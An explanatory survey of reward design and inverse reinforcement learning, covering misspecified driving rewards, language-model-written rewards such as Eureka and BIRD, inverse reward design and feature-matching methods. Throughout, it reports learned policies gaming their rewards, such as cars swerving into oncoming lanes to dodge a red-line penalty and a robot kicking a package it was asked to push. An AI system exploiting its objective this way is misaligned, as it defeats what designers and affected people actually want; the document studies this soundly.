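The best policy is always to move. A round trip takes 102 steps on average (100 in Common, one in Means and one in End) and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to reach Means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the designer notices that Means leads to End and gives it a reward of 1, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under the written reward, staying in Means now earns 1 per step, while a round trip earns 21/102, or about 0.21, per step. The learner therefore stays in Means for ever, which is the worst it could do under the true reward. Any reward above 0.198 for Means has this effect.

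The theorem covers rewards that mix up reward and value more generally. Apart from changes of scale and a constant, the written reward is

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V,$$

where *r* is the true reward, *V* is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of mixing. Means has a low reward but a high value, because the next step leads to End. The theorem says that for any fixed degree of mixing above zero, however small, the best policy for the written reward earns the worst possible average of −1, provided that the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving Common is small enough.

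With the numbers above, the written reward switches from favouring the best policy to favouring the worst at a β of about 6%. A mix of 95% true reward and 5% value still leads to the best policy, but a mix of 93% and 7% leads to the worst. If the goal is worth 1,000 and the chance of leaving Common is 1 in 10,000, a β of about 0.1% is enough to cause the switch.

The proof applies only to this example, and there is no general version yet. But it identifies two features to look for in a real task: the learner can reach the true goal only rarely, and it can stay at, or keep returning to, some useful step on the way. Driving often has both, since a car arrives once per trip but can keep to its lane or stop at a light many times.

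The Roach reward gives the car points at every step for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Jaeger and colleagues found that the car sometimes learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. In many training runs, the car eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

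Learning the reward from people doesn't always avoid the problem. Marklund and his co-authors focused mainly on rewards learned from people's choices between short recordings. People tend to favour a recording that ends somewhere promising, and the usual method treats this as evidence that the promising state is rewarding in itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, a program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

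### Are these just mistakes?

There is good evidence that some of these failures were particular designers' mistakes, which better designers could correct. Anyone can compare a crash with a parked car in a few minutes, and doing so would have exposed flaws in seven of the nine rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested a more general aid, which measures how well a candidate reward agrees with a person's preferences between sample behaviours. In a study of 11 practitioners using the same food-and-water game, the aid raised by 41% the rate at which they chose rewards that trained good policies. The aid needs the person's preferences, so it works by adding information about what people want.

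Jaeger and his co-authors replaced the Roach reward altogether. Their route-completion reward totals at most 100 per trip, so the car can't get more reward by waiting at lights. A collision ends the trip and subtracts 1 point. With much more training data, the resulting policy reached a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its original settings. But a hand-programmed driver with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73.

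This reward is a clear improvement, but it still fails the parking test because crashing halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, more than the 0 for staying parked. Jaeger and his co-authors kept the penalty small on purpose, so that a beginner wouldn't score worse by starting to drive. On a 2 km route, tolerating only one crash per million kilometres would require a penalty of about 50 million.

The best evidence for written rewards comes from Gigaflow, a simulator in which cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without demonstrations, and the resulting behaviour was robust and looked natural. In one long test, the system averaged more than 3 million simulated km between incidents, a much better record than the older driving papers might lead one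 to expect from a written reward.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) follows Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Its reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart. At the strictest setting, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points, as much as eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving, add. A car that drives for longer than that before crashing would therefore outscore a parked one here too. Gigaflow's record suggests that a lenient penalty does not have to lead to frequent crashes, probably because a well-trained car in a simulator can usually make progress without taking much risk.

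Other faults did show up in the driving. The reward penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to avoid it by swerving into the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found that about 16% were of this kind. Most of the others came from a difference between the training rules and the test rules. The cars also ignored many stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from give-way signs and the designers had chosen not to penalise crossing either. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 14% led to a dangerous situation.

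The reward was not the only cause. The policies were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, which ran very few red lights even though, as far as Sisask and his co-authors know, its reward treated red lights in much the same way. The stop-line fault also looks easy to fix by extending the line across the road. But someone first had to watch the recordings and recognise that driving round a red light is wrong, which the written reward did not express.

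The reply holds up fairly well for any single fault once someone has found it, but less well for the weights. Designers could take some of the weights from outside sources. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and Knox and his co-authors propose writing the whole driving reward in money. That would give the crash penalty a basis other than guesswork, but someone would still have to put a price on a frightened passenger or a blocked junction. Those prices would still be needed if a language model wrote the reward code. Knox says reward design has no best practices yet.

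A driver with a perfect safety record could still be hard to share a road with. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, so it adds a signal learned from human driving. Human drivers rely on conventions about when to yield and how large a gap to leave, and few of these appear in any of the rewards described here.

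## Can better ways of writing rewards solve the problem?

In the driving papers, people guess at the numbers in a reward, train a policy and guess again. A defender of written rewards could argue that this only shows how bad people are at writing rewards by hand. A language model can write a reward in seconds, and a simulator can test hundreds of them.

Written rewards also have practical advantages. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that reward code needs little compute to run in thousands of parallel simulations and that people can read it. A large reward model learned from data needs more compute and is hard to correct if it is wrong. Written rewards also don't require anyone to demonstrate the task, which helps when no person can do it or when the aim is to outperform people.

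### Letting a language model write the code

The best-known system of this kind is Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave it a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. Eureka then ran a loop:

1. The language model GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions as computer code.
2. A reinforcement learning program trains a policy on each candidate.
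3. A separate measure of success, the fitness function, scores each policy.
4. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scored best, and summarises how each term in that reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revised candidates.

Each search lasted five rounds, and Eureka ran five searches per task, so it could train up to 400 policies for one task. The summary in step 4 matters because you can't tell from a low score which term is at fault. In one example, where a robot hand has to turn an object, GPT-4 began with terms for the object's rotation and for keeping the fingers close to it. It later changed the formula for the distance term and added a penalty for spinning too fast. The result was a weighted sum, much like the ones people write for driving.

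On 83% of 29 tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the average improvement was 52% on a normalised scale. The comparison probably favoured the human rewards, because the researchers had tuned the training settings for them. Using a series of progressively harder exercises, Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen rapidly, which nobody had managed before. Text2Reward, a similar system, matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of 17 tasks, according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

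The main drawback of such methods is the computation they require. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that they need many full training runs, which some successors try to reduce. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one of these, CARD, which can refine a reward without training a policy every time. CARD stores successful and failed trajectories from earlier rounds and rejects a new reward that fails to score the successes above the failures.

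Each of these systems came with its own tests, which made them hard to compare. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the BIRD benchmark and ran six methods on simulated robot tasks. The same language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards, and every method except CARD, which uses less compute, trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of only the winner, had the best overall results on three of the benchmark's four sets of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest.

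The researchers also tested 30 design choices from these systems and from their own ideas. Only four clearly helped:

- scoring each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own candidate reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the fitness function
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

Adding reward-design tips or the simulator's source code to the prompt had no clear benefit. But two new methods that combined a few simple choices came first and second overall, so there is probably plenty of room to improve the search.

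### Who measures success?

Eureka's search has a compact description:

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(A(R)),$$

where *R* is a candidate reward, *A*(*R*) is the policy that results from training on it, and *F* is the fitness function. The language model writes *R*, but somebody has to supply *F*. In most of Eureka's tasks, *F* was 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Like the result of a chess game, this is easy to check but gives a learner little to go on, and Eureka is good at turning such a measure into a reward that is easier to learn from.

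BIRD measured how far the rewards from four methods were from the reference reward supplied with each task. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the rewards started much closer to the reference than random ones, but drifted slightly further away over five rounds. Closeness to the reference was also almost unrelated to how well the policies scored. A reward can therefore be good for training without accurately stating the goal, as long as *F* states the goal correctly.

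In driving, the fitness function *F* would have to include a number for how much progress makes up for a given risk of a crash. Designers already struggled to choose that number for the reward, and automating the search only moves it to *F*.

A good search can also produce the wrong behaviour if its fitness function is poor. Lee and colleagues asked for a humanoid robot that would walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The success test checked only whether the package arrived, and Eureka produced a robot that threw or kicked it. Their system, RDA, replaces the success test with a model that can interpret images. The model divides the instruction into steps, looks at recordings of each policy and describes what went wrong. RDA succeeded about as often as Eureka on the humanoid tasks and followed the instructions better, although another AI model did the grading.

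To see what behaviour earned high scores, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 recordings for whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. On the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. To check whether strange training runs were the cause, the researchers programmed two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a similar reward, so the fault was in the reference reward.

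On another task, a simulated assistive robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. This policy did badly on the simulator's separate score for human preferences, but the search wasn't using that score.

Two raters is very few, especially as both were authors of the study. They agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). The humanoid results are clearer, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Success usually looked more natural on other tasks. Across all the tasks, the raters considered 75 recordings largely complete, and only 11 of those looked very unnatural.

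Using an AI judge as the fitness function doesn't avoid the difficulty. In BIRD, the judge's ratings differed most from the benchmark scores on the best policies, where telling good from very good matters most to a search. Some failures, such as a robot pressing too hard, also can't be seen on video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that stronger search will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless the feedback also covers naturalness.

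People can act as the judges instead. The original version of REvolve, which was designed with driving in mind, asks people to choose between videos. Developers of language models also rely on people's choices when no program can check an answer. This may work well, but the people watching then supply the information about what counts as good driving, and the language model only turns it into code.

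### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach is to accept that the written reward will be wrong somewhere and not take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt paths and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so the robot may drive straight through it.

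Her reward is still good evidence of what she wants on dirt and grass. Inverse reward design estimates her true reward in four steps:

1. Describe each trajectory by its features, such as the number of squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. A reward is then a list of weights, one per feature.
2. Pick a possible set of true weights. Work out how a robot following the written reward would behave on the maps the engineer had in mind, and how much true reward this would earn.
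3. Assume that she is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces on those maps is good by her own standards.
4. Repeat this for other possible weights, and use Bayes' rule to find how probable each set is, given what she wrote.

The assumption in step 3 has the formula

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right).$$

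Here *w̃* stands for the weights the designer wrote, *w*\* for the true weights and *M̃* for the maps she had in mind. The robot's behaviour *π* produces trajectories *ξ* with features *φ*(*ξ*), so the expectation is the average true return. A higher *β* means more trust in her skill.

None of her maps contains lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero, and changing it from −100 to +100 makes no difference to the formula. The reward she wrote therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as before.

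Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful, though. Suppose it can take a short route across two squares of lava or a longer detour. Ignoring the lava, the short route scores −6 and the detour −10. The robot considers three lava weights equally likely:

| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −5 | −16 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

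A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava, just as it would if it maximised the reward as written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which is the detour.

In their simulations, this made the robot much better at avoiding lava, even without a lava detector. It worked less well when the robot first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it could then mistake lava for the target. The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors always agreed during testing but disagreed later. The robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

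The robot would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, because the engineer's maps contained neither. The lorry example shows the possible downside of this caution. Suppose a designer who tested only on dry roads wrote a crash penalty of 100. A true penalty of 4,000 would have produced the same driving there, so it remains plausible. In the rain, the decision switches from overtaking to staying behind the lorry at a penalty of 490. A car that takes the 100 literally therefore overtakes, while one that plans for the worst case stays behind. Staying behind is right if the designer's true penalty is 4,000, but needlessly slow if it is 100.

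Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors suggest that the robot could ask the designer in such cases. They didn't test the method on rewards from real designers, whose mistakes may not fit the formula. For instance, the people who wrote rewards for the food-and-water game by scoring how good each state looked ended up with rewards that failed in that same game. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one.

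### Helping people choose the weights

Later work used the same formula to make rewards easier to write. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment. For a room with a vase but no people, for example, the designer doesn't have to decide whether the robot should keep further away from vases or from people. The program treats each reward as evidence from its environment and estimates a single reward that accounts for all of them.

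In one study, 30 people set weights for a robot crossing five small maps. In another, 60 people did so for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them at once. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost by not behaving perfectly, by 69.8% in new environments.

In further tests with the maps, the advantage largely disappeared when every map contained all five types of terrain, because no map was then simpler than the whole problem. The time saved was also not statistically significant with three, seven or nine maps.

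A bigger limitation is that the screen showed participants the ideal path, so they didn't have to decide what the robot should do. They adjusted the weights until the robot followed that path. Inverse reinforcement learning takes such paths as its input, so a program could have tried to find the weights without the participants.

Designers may also overlook situations where their reward fails, a problem He and Dragan (2021) addressed in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. Their program searches for a road layout where the designer's next reward would reveal the most about what the designer wants. The designer sees how the car behaves there and revises the reward.

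They tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who produced 36 reward designs for a simulated car changing lanes. For comparison, the program sometimes chose layouts at random or those with the most vehicles and obstacles close to the car. They used seven tests to count faults such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road. The rewards designed with the most informative layouts led to the fewest faults.

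Crowded roads were often less useful than they looked, because earlier versions of the reward already handled them. In one of the informative layouts, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. Others led to narrow misses, which passed all seven tests but displeased the experts. But the program can only suggest situations that its simulator includes, and the designer still has to recognise bad driving and know how to correct it.

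### Comparing the reward's ranking with an expert's

The aid that helped practitioners in the food-and-water game, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, checks a reward without training a policy. An expert ranks some sample behaviours, and the reward ranks the same ones by their return. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

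It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* applies this to the reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The behaviours are arriving safely, staying parked, crashing, and a policy that crashes on one trip in ten. Most people would rank staying parked above the one-in-ten policy, but the reward does the opposite. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

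The coefficient detects the lenient penalty only because somebody included the one-in-ten policy. Without that policy, the rankings agree on all three remaining pairs and the coefficient is a perfect 1, although the reward hasn't changed. The coefficient also gives a disagreement about a fatal risk no more weight than one about comfort.

The practitioners in the food-and-water study only had to choose the better of two rewards. The expert's ranking came from the game's known true score, which driving doesn't have. The study also didn't count the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

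In a later study, 11 practitioners had a harder task, setting eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports that rewards from the six who saw the coefficient led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. These averages are very uncertain because the groups were so small. Those who saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

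The researchers then had a program choose the weights to match the expert's 148 comparisons between pairs of landings. Its rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time, about as often as the rewards of people who had the coefficient to help them. Once an expert had made the comparisons, having people set the weights offered no clear benefit. However, the well-tuned written reward supplied with the game did better than all of these, leading to a successful landing every time.

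The same method learned different driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. From 118 comparisons between recorded drives, it learned a collision penalty of almost zero for an aggressive driver and 2.4 for a timid one, compared with 0.5 in the default reward. The resulting drivers behaved very differently. People still chose the features and fixed all but two of the weights.

### What is left for the designer

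These methods could have prevented many of the mistakes in hand-written rewards. In the food-and-water game, Eureka's loop would reject a reward that made the player drink forever, because the policy would get a poor true score. Searching for road layouts that reveal flaws in a reward might also show that cars can swerve around a stop line, before anyone uses the reward on a real road.

These methods do less about rewards that suit only one learner. Eureka tests its candidate rewards with one learning algorithm and one group of settings, so the reward it selects might do badly with others. None of these methods can make up for a missing measurement either. If the simulator doesn't record whether a gap in traffic felt safe to the driver behind, neither a language model nor a person can include this in the reward.

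People still have to decide how to balance competing goals, whether they write a fitness function, rank recordings or correct a car's behaviour on an awkward road. For a task such as merging onto a motorway, experienced drivers may find it easier to show the right balance by driving than to express it in any of these ways.

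## How is a reward inferred from an expert's behaviour?

Behaviour is evidence about a reward only if some assumption connects the two. The oldest and strictest assumption is that the expert takes the best available action in every state. That assumption was enough to determine whether a lorry driver's crash penalty was above or below 4,990, and Ng and Russell worked out the same test for any task with a finite number of states and actions.

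### When is the expert's policy the best one?

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest case, where the learner knows the expert's whole policy and all the transition probabilities, and only the rewards are missing. To keep the notation short, call the expert's action *a*₁ in every state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action *a*,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

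- *R* is the unknown, a list with one reward for each state.
- *P*<sub>*a*₁</sub> is a table of transition probabilities for the expert's action. Each row is a current state and each column a possible next state.
- *P*<sub>*a*</sub> is the same table for the alternative action.
- *γ* is the discount.
- *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged when it multiplies it. The term (*I* − *γP*<sub>*a*₁</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> adds up all future visits to each state under the expert's policy, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying it by *R* gives the value of every state.
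- ⪰ 0 means that every entry in the resulting list is zero or more.

The expert's action must lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to. Choi and Kim (2011) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* that it is enough to check a single step away from the expert's policy, followed by a return to it.

For a driver who always follows the lorry, following leads to Behind, which is worth 5. Overtaking leads to a mixture worth 9.99 − 0.001*c*, where *c* is the crash penalty. The condition is therefore 5 − 9.99 + 0.001*c* ≥ 0, so the penalty must be at least 4,990, as before.

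That calculation took the rewards for Behind and Clear as given. If all three rewards are unknown, a great many combinations satisfy the condition, including zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among them. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the rule as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

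$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{s} \big(\text{gap between the expert's action and the next best in } s\big) - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

subject to the optimality condition and to a cap on the size of each reward. The first term favours rewards that clearly separate the expert's choices from the alternatives. The cap is necessary because doubling every reward would double every gap. The second term favours small rewards, and a larger *λ* leaves more states with a reward of exactly zero.

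The result can be odd. Take a driver who always overtakes, cap the rewards at 1 and set *λ* to 0.1. The gap in Behind works out as

$$0.999\,R(\text{Clear}) - R(\text{Behind}) + 0.0001\,R(\text{Crashed}),$$

so the program picks +1 for Clear, −1 for Behind and 0 for Crashed. Overtaking is the best policy by a wide gap under this reward, but there is no crash penalty at all. With *λ* at zero, the program would even give a crash the maximum reward, because that widens the gap by a ten-thousandth.

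Ng and Russell described their selection rules as heuristics, and later researchers changed them. Choi and Kim had more success adding up the gaps to all the other actions than using only the gap to the next best one, which is zero whenever two actions tie for best. Komanduru and Honorio studied the case where the transition probabilities are estimates, so a reward can pass the test under the estimates but fail it under the true probabilities. They required every gap to exceed a fixed amount, which also rules out the all-zero reward. With this change, the data needed to find a reward that passes under the true probabilities grows roughly with the square of the number of states. They also showed that for some policies no non-zero reward on states passes the test, and that in borderline cases no finite amount of data is enough.

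The bigger practical problem is that nobody has a driver's whole policy. A recording covers only the situations that came up, and a real road has too many states to give each one its own reward.

### Matching what the expert accumulates

Abbeel and Ng dealt with both problems by building the reward from features, which leaves only *k* weights to estimate, one per feature. If *φ*(*s*) lists the features of state *s*, the reward is

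$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

A policy's feature expectations, *μ*(*π*), are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

In the lorry example, the simplest features record which of the three states the car is in. The two policies then collect these totals:

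| Policy | Behind | Clear | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always overtake | 1 | 8.991 | 0.0009 |

The expected return of a policy is *w* · *μ*(*π*), so with weights of 0.5, 1 and −1,000, overtaking earns 0.5 + 8.991 − 0.9, or about 8.6, as before. This calculation separates the driver's behaviour (the row of the table) from the driver's preferences (the weights). Anyone can estimate the row by averaging over recordings, without knowing the weights.

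Two policies with the same row earn the same return whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the expert's row therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even though nobody knows what those standards are. If the match is only approximate, the loss is still limited:

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

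The difference in return between the learner and the expert under the true weights *w*\* can't exceed the length of *w*\* multiplied by the distance between their feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng scale the rewards so that the length of *w*\* is at most 1. If the learner's feature expectations are within *ε* of the expert's, its return is therefore at most *ε* lower than the expert's.

To find such a policy, they alternate between guessing a reward and optimising it:

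1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is *ε* or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Work out the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

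Step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, searches for a reward that would explain why the expert didn't behave like any of the policies tried so far. Step 4 then produces a policy that does well on that reward. The loop ends when no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny advantage over every policy already tried.

In the lorry example, the driver always overtakes and the loop starts with a policy that always follows. In step 2, the widest margin comes from weights that point from the learner's row of the table towards the driver's. The weights are about −0.71 for Behind, +0.71 for Clear and +0.00007 for Crashed. The best policy under these weights is to overtake. Its row is identical to the driver's, so the margin falls to zero and the loop stops.

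The learner now drives exactly like the driver. If the driver's real crash penalty is 1,000, both earn 8.6. But the weights give crashing a very small positive reward, because the driver crashes more often than a car that never overtakes. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward, and that their guarantees depend only on matching the feature expectations.

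In larger problems, the loop ends with a list of policies, and the only guarantee is that, whatever the true weights, at least one of them performs within *ε* of the expert. A person can inspect the list and choose one. Alternatively, the learner can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's. This never requires more than *k* + 1 policies.

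Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems about the cost. The number of rounds is at most a constant times

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon},$$

and to come within *ε* of the expert with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. Neither formula contains the number of states, which is the attraction of using features. The figures are still large. With 15 features, a discount of 0.9 and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the maximum possible return, the second formula asks for about 19,000 demonstrations to be 95% sure. It covers the worst case, though, and the experiments got by with far fewer.

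The theorems assume that the features can express the true reward. If the features leave something out, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest reward they miss in any state. This bound is small if they omit a slight preference for the middle lane, but large if they omit whether there is a pedestrian on the road.

### Sixty-four numbers and two minutes of driving

The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16. A few randomly chosen blocks had a positive reward, and an expert who knew the rewards moved around the grid optimally. Each attempted move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The learner had one feature per block and had to work out from the expert's movements how to collect as much reward as the expert did.

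Abbeel and Ng compared this method with three simple ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the demonstrations, and moved at random elsewhere. Another chose each action as often as the expert had in the surrounding block of squares, and the third always chose the expert's most common action in that block.

The learner that inferred a reward needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than the copying methods. The two methods that copied the expert block by block never reached that level, because the best move can differ between squares of the same block. Copying square by square can eventually reach it, but requires seeing the expert in most of the 16,384 squares, while the learner that infers a reward has only 64 weights to estimate. That learner needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel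 and Ng also revealed which blocks had any reward.

This setting was close to ideal for inferring a reward. The features could express the true reward exactly, and the learner knew all the transition probabilities, which the copying methods did not use. The copying methods were also very basic and could not generalise from one square to a similar one.

The second experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive on the verge at either side. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style.

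| Style | Learned weight for a collision | Time in collision, demonstration | Time in collision, learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars and prefer the right lane | −0.077 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Hit as many cars as possible | +0.234 | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Keep right, leaving the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | 0% | 0% |
| Drive on the right verge, returning to hit cars | +0.108 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | +0.009 | 6.0% | 5.4% |

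The learner reproduced every style, including the two that involved hitting cars on purpose. The algorithm does not distinguish good driving from bad, so the choice of demonstrator determines the learner's goal.

Most of the weights make sense. For the careful driver, the right lane had a weight of +0.032, the other two lanes about +0.008 each, and the left verge −0.044. But the last row of the table shows that a learned weight can be misleading. That driver was ignoring other cars, which suggests a collision weight of zero, but the learned weight is slightly positive because the demonstration contained collisions. This did no harm here because the middle lane's weight of +0.813 outweighed everything else.

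The drivers never wrote down a true reward, so nobody could score the learned driving against one. The researchers judged the styles by eye and also chose which policies to keep from the 30 rounds.

### When the expert isn't consistent

Real drivers overtake on some days and hang back on others. If every action has to be the best available, a driver who does both must be exactly indifferent between them, which implies a crash penalty of precisely 4,990. Inconsistent behaviour doesn't justify such a precise estimate.

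Margin methods have a similar weakness. Rawat and Rust relay the criticism that these methods require the expert to beat every alternative by a clear margin under a single reward, whereas real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the expert cared about. Matching feature expectations copes better with imperfect experts, but many different mixtures of policies can have the same feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng's method provides no principled way to choose among them.

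Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the strict assumption with a gentler one, that better trajectories are more likely. If a task has no randomness of its own, the probability that the expert produces a trajectory *ζ* is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

Here *f*<sub>*ζ*</sub> is the list of feature totals along the trajectory and *θ* is the list of weights, so *θ* · *f*<sub>*ζ*</sub> is the trajectory's reward. *Z*(*θ*) is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

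The exponential follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most even probability distribution over trajectories that still matches the expert's average feature totals. A less even distribution would favour some trajectories for reasons the features don't account for.

Ziebart and his co-authors use three equally good routes between two places to show how their maximum entropy model differs from earlier probabilistic methods. Route 3 separates from the others at the first junction, and routes 1 and 2 divide later. A model that assigns probabilities junction by junction gives route 3 50% and the others 25% each, and these figures change for the return journey. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third in both directions.

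To fit the weights, a program looks for those that make the recorded trajectories most likely. The direction in which to adjust them has a simple form:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

which is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's. If the expert's routes contain fewer turns than the model predicts, the program makes turns more costly. It stops when the totals match, and at that point Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

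### Working out the cost of a turn

With routes, it is easier to think in costs than in rewards. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in an extended abstract of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the formula this way, with probability falling exponentially as cost rises. Suppose a driver regularly makes two trips and has a choice of two routes for each:

| Trip | Route | Minutes | Turns | How often the driver takes it |
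|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 20 | 4 | 27% |
| First | B | 24 | 0 | 73% |
| Second | C | 20 | 2 | 73% |
| Second | D | 30 | 0 | 27% |

Let each minute cost *m* and each turn cost *q*. On the first trip, the driver takes B about 2.7 times as often as A, so A must cost 1 unit more than B:

$$(20m + 4q) - 24m = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad q = m + 0.25.$$

This equation alone doesn't settle the weights. Each row below explains the first trip perfectly:

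| Cost per minute | Cost per turn | A turn is worth | Predicted share taking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | Any number of minutes | 38% |
| 0.19 | 0.44 | 2.3 minutes | 73% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 minutes | 99.9% |

They disagree about the second trip, which therefore tells them apart. The driver takes C about 2.7 times as often as D, so

$$30m - (20m + 2q) = 1.$$

Substituting *q* = *m* + 0.25 gives 8*m* = 1.5. The costs are therefore about 0.19 per minute and 0.44 per turn, so this driver will drive about 2.3 extra minutes to avoid a turn.

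A program would reach the same answer by repeatedly correcting its guesses. If it starts with a penalty of 0.2 per turn and 0.2 per minute, it predicts a total of 3.7 turns and 43.7 minutes over the two trips. The driver averages fewer turns (2.5) and more minutes (45.6), so the program raises the penalty per turn, lowers the penalty per minute and predicts again.

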